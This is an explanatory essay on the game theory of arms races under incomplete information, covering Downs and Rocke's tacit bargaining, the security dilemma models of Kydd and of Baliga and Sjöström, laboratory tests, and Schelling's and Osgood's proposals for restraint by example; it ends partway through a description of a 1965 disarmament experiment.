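# Arms races under incomplete information: tacit bargaining and the Downs and Rocke account of arms control

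## Arms races, hidden information and bargaining by action

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their weapons, each at least partly because the other is doing so. The political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of arms races includes Britain and France from 1840, Argentina and Chile from 1890, and the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946. Races are expensive, and sometimes both sides would like to stop. Stopping is hard when no higher authority can enforce a promise, neither side is sure what the other wants, and each sees only part of what the other builds. In the second half of the 1980s, George Downs, a political scientist, and David Rocke, a mathematician and statistician, studied what states can achieve under those conditions through their actions alone.

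The earliest mathematical account of arms races had no decisions in it. In 1919 Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described a race with a pair of differential equations, which textbooks now usually write as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here x and y are the two sides' stocks of arms, and k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's stock. The terms a and b measure how much cost and public resistance slow each side's own building, while g and h are standing grievances that push each side to arm whatever its rival does. If ab is larger than kl, the two stocks settle at a steady level; if kl is larger, they grow without limit. The political scientist James Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that states in this model react automatically rather than make choices. The model cannot represent a state that holds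 back in the hope that its rival will follow.

### One race, several motives

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), by Downs and Rocke, defines an arms race by what each side prefers. If each of two states can either arm or restrain itself, there are four possible outcomes. The situation is an arms race if each state prefers mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. This is the only requirement, so states with quite different aims can end up in an arms race.

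Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, found it convenient to study each side's preferences separately before combining them into games. Each table here likewise shows one state's preferences, ranking the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 1 |
| State arms | 4 | 2 |

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
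|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 1 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 2 | 1 |
| State arms | 4 | 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by informing on the other. In an arms race with this structure, each state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't arm, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival does. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if neither had armed.

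In the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. A state with stag hunt preferences likes mutual restraint best, even compared with arming while its rival holds back. It arms only if it expects the rival to arm.

A state in deadlock prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint, so no agreement in which both sides simply hold back can make it better off. It may expect to win the race, or it may want the weapons for use against somebody else.

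In all three tables the state would rather arm alongside its rival than restrain itself alone, so all three meet the definition, and an observer who sees only two growing arsenals cannot tell which table applies. The two rivals may also have different tables. If a stag-hunt state faces a deadlock state, the deadlock state arms in any case and is content with the race. The stag-hunt state expects this and arms to avoid its worst outcome, but it regrets the race.

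The definition excludes Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, because a Chicken player ranks mutual escalation last and would rather back down alone. Downs and colleagues set Chicken aside as too unstable to describe years of continued arming. They add that some of the excluded games can still lead to a race when information is imperfect. For example, two Chicken players will both arm if each wrongly expects the other to give way.

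What could end the race depends on which payoff table applies. Reassurance may be enough between two stag-hunt states, but prisoner's-dilemma states also need a reason not to take advantage of each other. Neither helps in deadlock unless something changes the states' preferences. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) passes on Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars turn to the more interesting games too quickly. Oye compares it with the advice to medical students to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. An analyst who sees conflict, he argues, should suspect deadlock before asking why the states failed to realise a shared interest. Lichbach's (1990) *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* uses the utility functions behind Richardson-type models to work out which game a given rivalry is. People who write about AI now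 have the same dispute, as the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows.

### Two kinds of ignorance

A government may not know what its rival is like, or it may not know what its rival is doing. Discussions of "uncertainty" in arms races often do not distinguish between these problems, though a state can have either one without the other.

Private information is something one side knows about itself and the other does not, such as its aims or strength. A navy with perfect photographs of a rival's shipyards may still not know whether the rival wants the ships for attack or defence. Imperfect monitoring means that one side sees the other's actions only with error. A government may be quite sure that its rival wants to keep to a limit of twelve ships, but be unable to tell whether it is building twelve or fifteen. Better photographs would solve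 this monitoring problem but would do little to reveal what the rival wants the ships for.

In practice, uncertainty about a rival's actions and uncertainty about its aims reinforce each other. Downs and colleagues name four sources of uncertainty in arms races: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Imperfect intelligence is a failure to see actions. Misrepresentation can hide actions or aims. Interpretation means inferring aims from actions, which observers often do badly. Problems of control arise when a government's armed services or ministries do something other than what its leaders decided. Even a rival that sees the result accurately will then draw the wrong conclusion about the leaders' intentions. Oye adds that the two sides may not even agree on what counts as a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union held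 markedly different views of what would violate the terms of détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s.

Game theorists model private information by assuming that each player is one of several types. A type is a hidden characteristic, such as how much the player gains from arming. Each side knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the other's possible types. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for every type on each side, in which no type could do better by changing only its own plan. The plans must cover even the types that a player is not, because the rival must consider those types when deciding what to do.

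Suppose that the ranks in the tables are amounts of benefit, and that each state is either a stag-hunt type or a deadlock type. Deadlock types always arm. Suppose also that stag-hunt types plan to restrain themselves, and that a stag-hunt state puts the probability p on its rival being the same type. Restraint then brings it 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and arming brings 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. At 60 percent, restraint brings 2.8 and arming brings 2.6, so the state restrains itself. At 40 percent, restraint brings 2.2 and arming brings 2.4, so the state arms, and so does a rival that reasons in the same way, even if both would have liked mutual restraint best. Arming by every state is also an equilibrium at any value of p, because when all stag-hunt types plan to arm, restraint brings 1 and arming brings 2.

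In a prisoner's dilemma that two states play only once, each state arms regardless of what it believes about its rival. Beliefs start to matter when the states expect to play again.

### Repeated play and the weight of the future

If a prisoner's dilemma repeats, a state that is tempted to arm has to set the gain it would make now against the restraint it would lose later. How that comes out depends on how much the state cares about later. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round, so that δ = 0.9 means that the next round counts for nine tenths as much as this one. Suppose both sides restrain themselves, and each will arm for ever once it sees the other arm. Keeping to restraint is worth 3 in every round. Cheating is worth 4 once and 2 in every round after that. Restraint pays if

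$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when δ is at least one half. The same threat is useless against a deadlock state. Such a state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 3 from mutual arming, so the threatened punishment is an improvement.

Whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Downs and colleagues suggest that if a state can see and answer its rival's move within a week, the race should be treated as a game played once a week. Slower detection in effect lengthens each round, so the cheat receives the payoff of 4 for longer. If the rival needs k rounds to notice, restraint is worthwhile only when δᵏ is at least one half. With yearly rounds and a δ of 0.9, a state would gain from cheating only if it stayed hidden for seven years or more. A fixed delay simplifies real intelligence, which also produces signs of cheating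 where there was none.

Oye argues that repetition helps only if the two sides expect to go on dealing with each other and one round does not much change the stakes of the next. Yearly decisions about military budgets come close to meeting these conditions. A surprise attack when attackers have the advantage fails the second, because it alters everything that follows. Leaders in their last term may care less about later rounds than leaders who face re-election. In theory, a known final round would also undermine restraint, because neither side has a reason for restraint in that round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye gives this little weight in world politics, where governments seldom know which round will be the last.

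Fearon is less satisfied with the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of arming, because weapons accumulate, so each round changes the next, and a state that has built them can choose to attack. In Fearon's alternative, two equally matched states build until a one-round head start would no longer let either win a war, then stop without any agreement. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, and at three units each if one and a half times is enough. The criticism applies only partly to Downs and Rocke, whose 1987 simulation carries each side's level of arms over from turn to turn but lets states choose only how much to build, not whether to fight. In Fearon's main model, both states fully know each other's aims, which Downs and Rocke were unwilling to assume.

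### Tacit bargaining

Downs and Rocke use "tacit bargaining" to mean an attempt to change another state's choices through one's own behaviour rather than through formal or informal diplomacy. Their examples in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* come from outside arms control: a government answers trade barriers with a retaliatory tariff, a state at war holds back its chemical weapons in the hope that the enemy will do the same, and a government short of money adopts an austerity programme to persuade foreign banks to keep lending.

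Tacit bargaining differs from negotiation because states communicate through actions, such as setting a tariff or leaving gas unused. Downs and Rocke distinguish it from coercion because the outcome depends partly on joint, voluntary behaviour. A state that withholds its chemical weapons cannot bring about a war without gas by itself, because the enemy must also choose restraint.

The tariff shows that the line between coercion and tacit bargaining is not sharp. It is a punishment, and the government it targets may well feel coerced. It still counts as bargaining because its purpose is lower barriers on both sides, and the other government can keep refusing to lower its own. Tacit bargaining therefore includes both punishment and reward, and a state that builds arms faster to win a rival's cooperation is practising it just as much as one that slows down.

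Rivals usually talk as well as act. Downs and Rocke argue that states rarely rely on purely tacit or purely formal bargaining, and that the theory of tacit bargaining becomes more relevant the more they rely on actions. The games above suggest why actions remain important even when states negotiate. A deadlock state has a strong incentive to present itself as a stag-hunt state, since it gains most when only its rival holds back. A signed limit also does not enforce itself, so each side still watches what the other builds and decides in each round whether to keep complying. Those decisions are moves in a tacit bargain.

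Tacit bargaining through actions can also fail, because the rival has to notice an action and interpret it correctly. Soldiers can generally tell whether the enemy has used gas, but a slower rate of missile production is harder to detect. An observer who does detect it may attribute it to a budget crisis, a technical failure or the retirement of old stock.

### Downs and Rocke's works

Downs and Rocke were colleagues at the University of California, Davis, when they began this research. Downs later taught at Princeton and New York University, and died in 2015. Rocke took a doctorate in mathematics and came to Davis in 1980 to teach in its management school, according to UC Davis' *Biography*. He later held a chair in biostatistics. In an obituary on the political science site Good Authority, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita credited Downs as the first to identify how states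 can use tacit bargaining to resolve arms races without coercion. Bueno de Mesquita was Downs's friend and co-author, however, and the general idea is older. The 1987 article cites Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and Robert Axelrod's work on tit for tat, the strategy of starting with restraint and then copying the rival's last move.

Their main works on bargaining between states are these:

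- 1985, with their Davis colleague Randolph Siverson: *Arms Races and Cooperation* compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow a race.
- 1987: *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* uses simulations to ask when a state unsure of its rival's preferences should try a one-sided cut.
- 1990: the book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, which the University of Michigan Press reissued in 2025, extends the analysis to keeping treaties.
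- 1995: Downs and Rocke's *Optimal Imperfection?* turns to uncertainty inside states and its effect on international institutions.

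## The view that fear of a hostile rival is enough to cause a race

Two states that both like mutual restraint best can still end up in an arms race, because each may suspect that the other would rather have an advantage. In the strongest version of this view, even a tiny doubt is enough. This idea, the security dilemma, goes back to John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951. Work in the 1970s put much of the blame on leaders who misread each other, but later theorists showed that a race could happen even when leaders made no such mistake.

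### Jervis and the security dilemma

The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasts this with security inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. A fleet strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open, however, could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis considers this reassurance inadequate because the fleet could endanger Japan whatever Britain wished.

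Jervis used the stag hunt to describe cases where peace is everyone's first choice. A hunter may still desert because he doubts that the others understand the plan, can resist a passing rabbit, or trust one another. Voicing these doubts makes the others more likely to desert too. How much doubt a hunter can tolerate depends on what he stands to lose. If he will starve unless he eats today, he takes the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A state that a surprise attack could destroy is in much the same position, while a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

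Misperception makes this worse. Leaders who assume that everyone knows their aims are peaceful will conclude that a rival who arms in response must be aggressive. At a Senate hearing in 1949, the American secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviet Union planned to attack. Leaders may also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. He favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would. In an earlier book, Jervis (1976) argued that the dilemma also gives leaders inflexible images of their own intentions and their rivals', and that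 these images feed the spiral.

If misperception is the cause, leaders who understand the dilemma should be able to escape it. But they may then make the opposite mistake. Jervis thought that the British, with the First World War in mind, were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

It is less clear whether leaders who made neither mistake would still race. Jervis allowed for this possibility, since hunters who know they share a goal may still fail to reach it. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, interprets the dilemma as a rational foundation for the spiral. Showing this required a model in which states draw only the conclusions the evidence supports.

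### Kydd: suspicion without bias

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (1997), models two states, each of which is either greedy or a security seeker and knows only its own type. Each gathers unreliable intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. Neither sees the other's intelligence, so each is unsure how much its rival fears it. The states then choose whether to build weapons, and either may attack.

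In one equilibrium of this model, trusting security seekers hold back, while fearful security seekers and greedy states build. Suppose that 20 percent of rivals are greedy, 40 percent are fearful security seekers and 40 percent are trusting security seekers. A state that sees its rival build can rule out the trusting group. That leaves 20 greedy rivals for every 40 fearful ones, so the chance that the rival is greedy rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. Under Acheson's reasoning, which allowed for no fearful rivals, the chance would be 100 percent. Some increase in suspicion is therefore justified, but misperception makes the increase larger than it should be.

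Trust can grow by the same reasoning. A rival that does not build must be a trusting security seeker, so early restraint reveals its type. Restraint is a costly signal, an action that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. The risk has to be moderate, because a greedy state will also make a concession that has no military value, while a peaceful state will refuse one that is very dangerous. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from racing and war, are especially likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful.

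Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a later version of Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Each pair played twice, and the experimenters varied how much money was at stake in the first round. "Benign" players earned most from mutual cooperation, and "hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. As Kydd's theory predicts, first-round cooperation was better evidence of a benign partner when it risked more money. But fear was harder to remove than the theory predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of the pairs in which both were benign still failed to cooperate in the second round, even with first-round stakes in the middle range, where signalling should work best.

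A one-in-three chance of a benign partner is a pessimistic assumption, though. Kydd's security seekers have no reason to build if greedy states are rare enough, and the same was true of the stag-hunt states in the previous section's two-type example. On this evidence, fear causes a race only when there is a substantial risk that the rival is hostile.

### Baliga and Sjöström: how a rare type can make everyone arm

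The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström reached a more disturbing result by replacing the two types with a continuous range. In their model, from *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), two states simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. This table shows what one state receives.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 0 | −d |
| State arms | μ − c | −c |

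The cost of arming is c, the gain from having the new weapons when the rival does not is μ, and the loss from being without them when the rival has them is d. Both states know μ and d, but each knows only its own c, which is its type. This cost includes more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low cost, and one who badly wants to spend the money on fighting poverty has a high one. The two states' costs are independent, so a state cannot infer its rival's cost from its own.

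A state whose cost lies between μ and d has the stag-hunt preferences described in the previous section. A state whose cost is below μ arms whatever its rival does, but even this tough type prefers mutual restraint, which gives it 0, to mutual arming, which gives it −c. It therefore has prisoner's dilemma preferences rather than deadlock preferences, and no state in this model benefits when both arm.

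Let p be the chance that the rival arms. Arming then brings (1 − p)μ − c on average, and restraint brings −pd. A state therefore arms if

$$c \leq (1-p)\mu + pd$$

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let arming alone gain 0.05, let being caught unarmed lose 1.2, and let costs be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 5 percent of states with costs below 0.05 always arm. Every state knows this and puts the chance that its rival arms at 5 percent or more. With p at 0.05, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.1075, so all states with costs up to 0.1075 arm, or about 11 percent. When states expect 11 percent of rivals to arm, 17 percent arm. The share then rises to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69 and 84 percent, until every state arms.

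Each state can reason through these steps before anyone has built anything, so the race begins at once. Making the tough types rarer doesn't prevent it. If arming alone gains only 0.01, so that 1 percent of states always arm, the climb takes eighteen steps instead of ten but still ends with every state arming. Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral in 1960 using the example of a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Each would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

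Baliga and Sjöström give an exact test of whether the climb reaches everyone. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is c or less, and let every type's cost be below d. The multiplier condition is

$$F(c)\,d \geq c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to the highest cost}$$

The left-hand side is the loss that a state with cost c can expect from restraint if all types with lower costs arm. If, for every type, this loss is at least as large as the cost of arming, each type arms because those with lower costs do, and the only equilibrium is one in which every type arms. This holds for any μ above zero, however small. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types do not arm. In the illustration, F(c) equals c, so the condition requires 1.2c to be at least c, which is always true.

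### Why the spread of types matters

Keep the same 5 percent of states that always arm, but let all the others have costs between 0.5 and 1. A 5 percent risk still persuades only states with costs up to 0.1075 to arm, and now there are no such states beyond the original 5 percent. The climb stops where it started. The multiplier condition fails: at a cost of 0.4, for example, F(c)d is only 0.06. (The paper's proofs need a few types at every level of cost, but scattering a handful across the gap barely changes the result.)

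The race would also stop if the other 95 percent had costs between 0.45 and 0.55. The average cost would then be slightly lower than in the even spread, so a higher cost of arming is not needed to stop the race. Fear spreads from one type to the next only if some types need just a little more reason to arm. An even spread always includes such types, but a cluster of similar types some way from the edge does not. A government can therefore tolerate a small chance that its rival is hostile if it is fairly sure what the rival is like otherwise. A race is more likely when the government's knowledge of its rival is vague, even if almost every possible rival is peaceful.

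A gap makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With costs between 0.5 and 1, everyone arming is still an equilibrium. If states start by expecting more than about 68 percent of possible rivals to arm, the reasoning leads even those with the highest costs to arm.

The contagion also requires each state to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knows that one state's cost is 0.5, that state can accept a 5 percent risk. Its rival knows this, and so has no reason to arm unless it is one of the few that always arm. Openness by one government can therefore be enough to make restraint possible.

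The formula also captures Jervis's point about vulnerability. If a state caught unarmed loses 0.8 instead of 1.2, the climb with evenly spread costs stalls at 20 percent, because the mildest states now lose more by arming than by being cheated. The model therefore fits best where a single missed step could be disastrous. Downs and Rocke studied a different situation, in which states build a little each year, can respond to what they see, and so have less to fear from any one decision.

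### How talk can prevent the race

Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström count an arms control treaty as cheap talk because no court can enforce it. Such a treaty can be expected to fail because every type of state wants its rival to hold back, so every type has a reason to send the most reassuring message, and a message that everyone sends carries no information. An arrangement in which tough states say "Hawk" and mild ones say "Dove" doesn't help. A rival that hears "Hawk" will tend to arm in self-defence, so the tough states would want to say "Dove" as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this arrangement leads to a race with certainty.

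They found a less obvious arrangement that works. States with the lowest costs are "very tough", those with slightly higher costs are "fairly tough", and the rest, usually the great majority, are mild ("normal" in the paper). Very tough and mild states both say "Dove", and only the fairly tough say "Hawk". The table shows what happens next.

| | Rival very tough (says "Dove") | Rival fairly tough (says "Hawk") | Rival mild (says "Dove") |
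|---|---|---|---|
| State very tough (says "Dove") | Both arm | Both arm | State arms alone |
| State fairly tough (says "Hawk") | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| State mild (says "Dove") | Rival arms alone | Both arm | Neither arms |

The toughest and mildest states both say "Dove" because they care most about keeping the rival unarmed, and that message is the most likely to do so. A very tough state says it so that it can arm against a rival that trusts it. A mild state says it sincerely and accepts a small risk that its rival is very tough. A fairly tough state cares more about not being left unarmed against an armed rival. It will hold back if its rival does, but its cost of arming is low enough that it won't accept the mild state's risk. Saying "Hawk" usually causes a race, but the state always knows what its rival will do next. Two hawks can both hold back, because each has shown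 that it is not a type that always arms.

This prevents the contagion by opening a gap in the even spread of types. After both sides have said "Dove", each knows that the other is not one of the fairly tough types. Those types would have passed the fear on to milder ones, so without them mild states can restrain themselves.

As the always-arm types become rarer, the chance of a race falls from one towards zero, though not especially fast. With the illustration's numbers, including 5 percent of states that always arm, the paper's equations imply that 21 percent of states are very tough, 15 percent fairly tough and 64 percent mild. Both sides then arm 30 percent of the time, one side arms alone 27 percent of the time, and neither arms 43 percent of the time. If only one state in a thousand always arms, both arm about 3 percent of the time and one arms alone about 12 percent. Some deception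 is unavoidable, because in any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, the always-arm types sometimes arm against a peaceful rival. Talk can also fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear.

Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical leaders. Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British, is their insincere dove. Ronald Reagan is their hawk, because he called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks. The match is loose, since in their equilibrium a hawk ends up showing restraint only when it meets another hawk, and Mikhail Gorbachev does not fit that description well.

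### Where talk should fail

Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because no message can change either state's decision to arm. That game has no equivalent of the fairly tough type, which is willing to match its rival and so has a reason to reveal itself. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their result does not apply where striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. Talk can help when a state doubts what its rival wants, but not when its warning system wrongly detects an attack, which is a problem of imperfect monitoring.

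Talk may fail even between states that both prefer restraint, if they are unsure of a fact about the world that affects them both. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, consider two countries that are unsure whether current weapons favour attack or defence. If they favour attack, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if they favour defence, it is a stag hunt. Each country estimates the balance with a small error. A country whose estimate clearly favours attack arms. A country whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence thinks that its rival's may well be less so, and it arms too. The same reasoning then leads countries with estimates still more favourable to defence to arm. Both countries arm even when both are certain that the game is a stag hunt and each is certain that the other knows it, because each is still unsure whether the other knows that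 it knows, and so on.

When Acharya and Ramsay let one country speak first, with a finite set of messages, cooperation still never occurred. When both could speak, with two messages each, they found conditions under which it again never occurred. They could not prove a general rule, but their results suggest that the hopeful conclusion about talk depends on leaders being uncertain about each other's private costs rather than about the weapons themselves.

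### A laboratory test

Humera Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's model on 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played one game for money against an anonymous partner, choosing between "Option X" (arming) and "Option Y" (not arming). A player who armed against an unarmed partner gained 5 points, and the unarmed partner lost 11. One player in ten had an arming cost of 3, low enough that arming was always the better choice, and four in ten had a cost of 5.1. The remaining half, the mild type, had a cost of 8 in the treatments designed to satisfy the multiplier condition and 9 in the others. In half of the treatments, partners could exchange free-form messages for three minutes before playing.

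| Number of players out of 40 who armed | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition fails | 22 | 3 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 | 3 |

Talk had a very large effect. The multiplier condition had no effect that Khan could distinguish from chance (p = 0.36), although in theory all 40 players should have armed when it held and there were no messages. Khan suggests that people may not reason through so many steps about what others think. This is plausible, but the test was weak. A mild player with a cost of 8 who expected half of all possible partners to arm would earn the same on average from arming or not arming, so not arming was no mistake. Fear did seem to matter, since players who expected their partner to arm were significantly more likely to arm themselves.

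In one respect, talk had a larger effect than the theory predicts. According to the instructions, two of the twenty players in every session were of a type that always earned more by arming, which makes four in each treatment. Only three players armed in each treatment with messages, so at least one of the four must have held back, giving up £1 if the partner held back too. Three minutes of conversation may have created a sense of obligation that the model leaves out. Khan also cites an experiment by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which talking face to face increased cooperation in a public-goods game. Such games usually have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheap talk should have no effect. Governments that exchange assurances through diplomats may feel less bound by them than two students who have just talked to each other.

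## The view that restraint can be won by example

In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half and see whether the Soviet Union followed. The United States would send half of its missile submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, bury half of its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth, and put half of its strategic bombers into storage. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cut would become permanent. The proposal, which *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* quotes, also included 400 new single-warhead missiles.

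The cut would have been the offer, with no need to negotiate a treaty first. Downs and Rocke asked when such offers could succeed. The case for optimism came mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling, the psychologist Charles Osgood and the political scientist Robert Axelrod. All three believed that hostile states could restrain each other by example, but they disagreed about how precise an offer should be and whether to back it with threats.

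### Limits that both sides can recognise

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, began with people who want to cooperate but cannot speak to each other. A man who loses his wife in a department store has to guess where she will go while she guesses where he will go. They have a good chance of meeting if one place seems obvious to both. Schelling called such a place a focal point. He tested the idea informally by asking people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched their partner, and 36 of 42 chose heads.

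Focal points also worked when the players wanted different things. In one puzzle, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Each wanted as much land as possible, but they would avoid a battle only if they chose the same line, since any overlap or gap would lead to one. The map showed a river, and 28 people drew their line exactly along it. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. A commander on the worse side of the river still did better by choosing it, because no other line had much chance of matching the rival's.

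Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, which Schelling regarded as a largely tacit agreement. They could have observed some other limit, such as using gas only in defence or only against soldiers, but then they would have had to settle how much gas to allow, where and against whom. Two enemies who can't discuss those details are unlikely to choose the same ones, and a limit of no gas avoids the problem because it leaves no such details to settle.

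Conspicuous limits also make it safer to concede. If a negotiator drops from 60 percent to 50, the other side can believe that the concessions will stop there, whereas a drop to 49 suggests that more will follow. Garwin's cut of half had some of this clarity, but the two countries had different mixes of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so half of one arsenal was not obviously equal to half of the other.

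In an essay from the same year, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling applied the argument to arms control. A government could do what it wanted its rival to do, and continue only as long as the rival did something comparable. The United States and the Soviet Union were then pausing nuclear tests without a signed agreement or inspections. Schelling thought that each held back because it expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself. (The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.) A pause in all tests was easier to sustain than one that allowed tests of certain sizes or at certain altitudes, though a complete ban might happen to favour one side.

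This approach does not require trust. Schelling pointed out that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass because they distrusted each other. But the rival must understand what an action is for. Suppose the United States built more missile submarines because they could survive a surprise attack and so would not have to fire quickly in a crisis. That might make both countries safer, but without an explanation it would look like any other build-up. Negotiators who misunderstand each other's motives can still agree on a text, but governments that communicate through actions have no text to rely on.

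Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed a general theory from these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces a passage in which they describe the military relationship between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to reduce the cost and danger of arming, and to limit the violence if war comes. On this view, arms control is a part of military strategy that needs the enemy's cooperation. It may be a treaty, a tacit understanding or a one-sided step, and it may even involve more weapons of some types, as Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) notes.

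Most of Schelling's successful examples, however, concern the use of weapons, and he acknowledged in the essay that the superpowers' tacit understandings dealt more with what they did with their weapons than with what they possessed. A bomber on patrol either crosses a line or stays behind it, but an arms race is largely about numbers of weapons, and no equally natural line separates 1,000 missiles from 1,100.

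### Osgood's plan for an arms race in reverse

Osgood proposed moving in small steps. One country announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out and invites its rival to respond. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* he called the plan "an arms race in reverse" and compared it to courtship rather than marriage, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). He named it GRIT, which in his later wording stands for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) sets out ten rules for it. The first four protect the country that moves first, the next three encourage a response, and the last three show that the offer is genuine.

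1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. Osgood saw them as a secure base from which to take limited risks.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack, and start reducing them in the regions where tension is lowest.
3. Match the risk of each step to the rival's response so far. If the rival reciprocates, take larger steps. If it does not, continue with steps of about the same size.
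4. Vary the type and location of the steps, so that no single part of the country's defences becomes weak and the rival doesn't feel pressed in one area.
5. Make it clear that the aim is to reduce tension, and do not mix the steps with threats. Osgood thought that threats and conciliatory promises destroy each other's credibility.
6. Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy. Do not start with a large, sudden one, because the rival may take it for weakness.
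7. Invite the rival to respond in some way, but do not specify exactly how. A precise demand implies a threat, and Osgood believed that a voluntary response did most to soften the rival's own attitude.
8. Carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
9. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond.
10. Choose steps that are unambiguous and easy to verify.

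Garwin's proposal breaks several of these rules. It starts with a very large cut, specifies the desired response and sets a deadline for the rival. The deadline limits how long the Soviet Union could take advantage of the United States, but Osgood would have expected it to sound like an ultimatum. The 400 new missiles would have made matters worse, since a suspicious Soviet observer could have taken them for the plan's real purpose.

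The ninth rule is the most contentious, because a rival that never responds still collects one concession after another. Osgood replied that each concession carries only a small risk, and that doing nothing in a nuclear arms race is risky too. If the concessions are cuts in weapons, the first two rules also require them to stop at some point. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that the ten-rule version emphasizes protection against a rival that cheats much more than the original did. She also reports an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that larger steps are more tempting to exploit and that nothing in the plan ensures that a rival who was reliable when little was at stake will remain so.

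It was also uncertain whether the Soviet Union wanted to reciprocate. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, sympathised with the strategy and credited it with some part in the test ban treaty of 1963. But he thought its supporters relied on the two systems growing more alike, and he saw little evidence that this would end their rivalry. He also expected resistance at home from workers whose jobs depended on making weapons.

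### A disarmament game in the laboratory

In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues studied how conciliatory gestures affect a rival when people can disarm by degrees. They put 128 male students into 64 pairs whose members could not see or hear each other. Each player had 20 chips, which began white side up, and chose how many to turn over to the blue side in each of 55 games. For half of the pairs, the white sides showed missiles and the blue sides showed factories.

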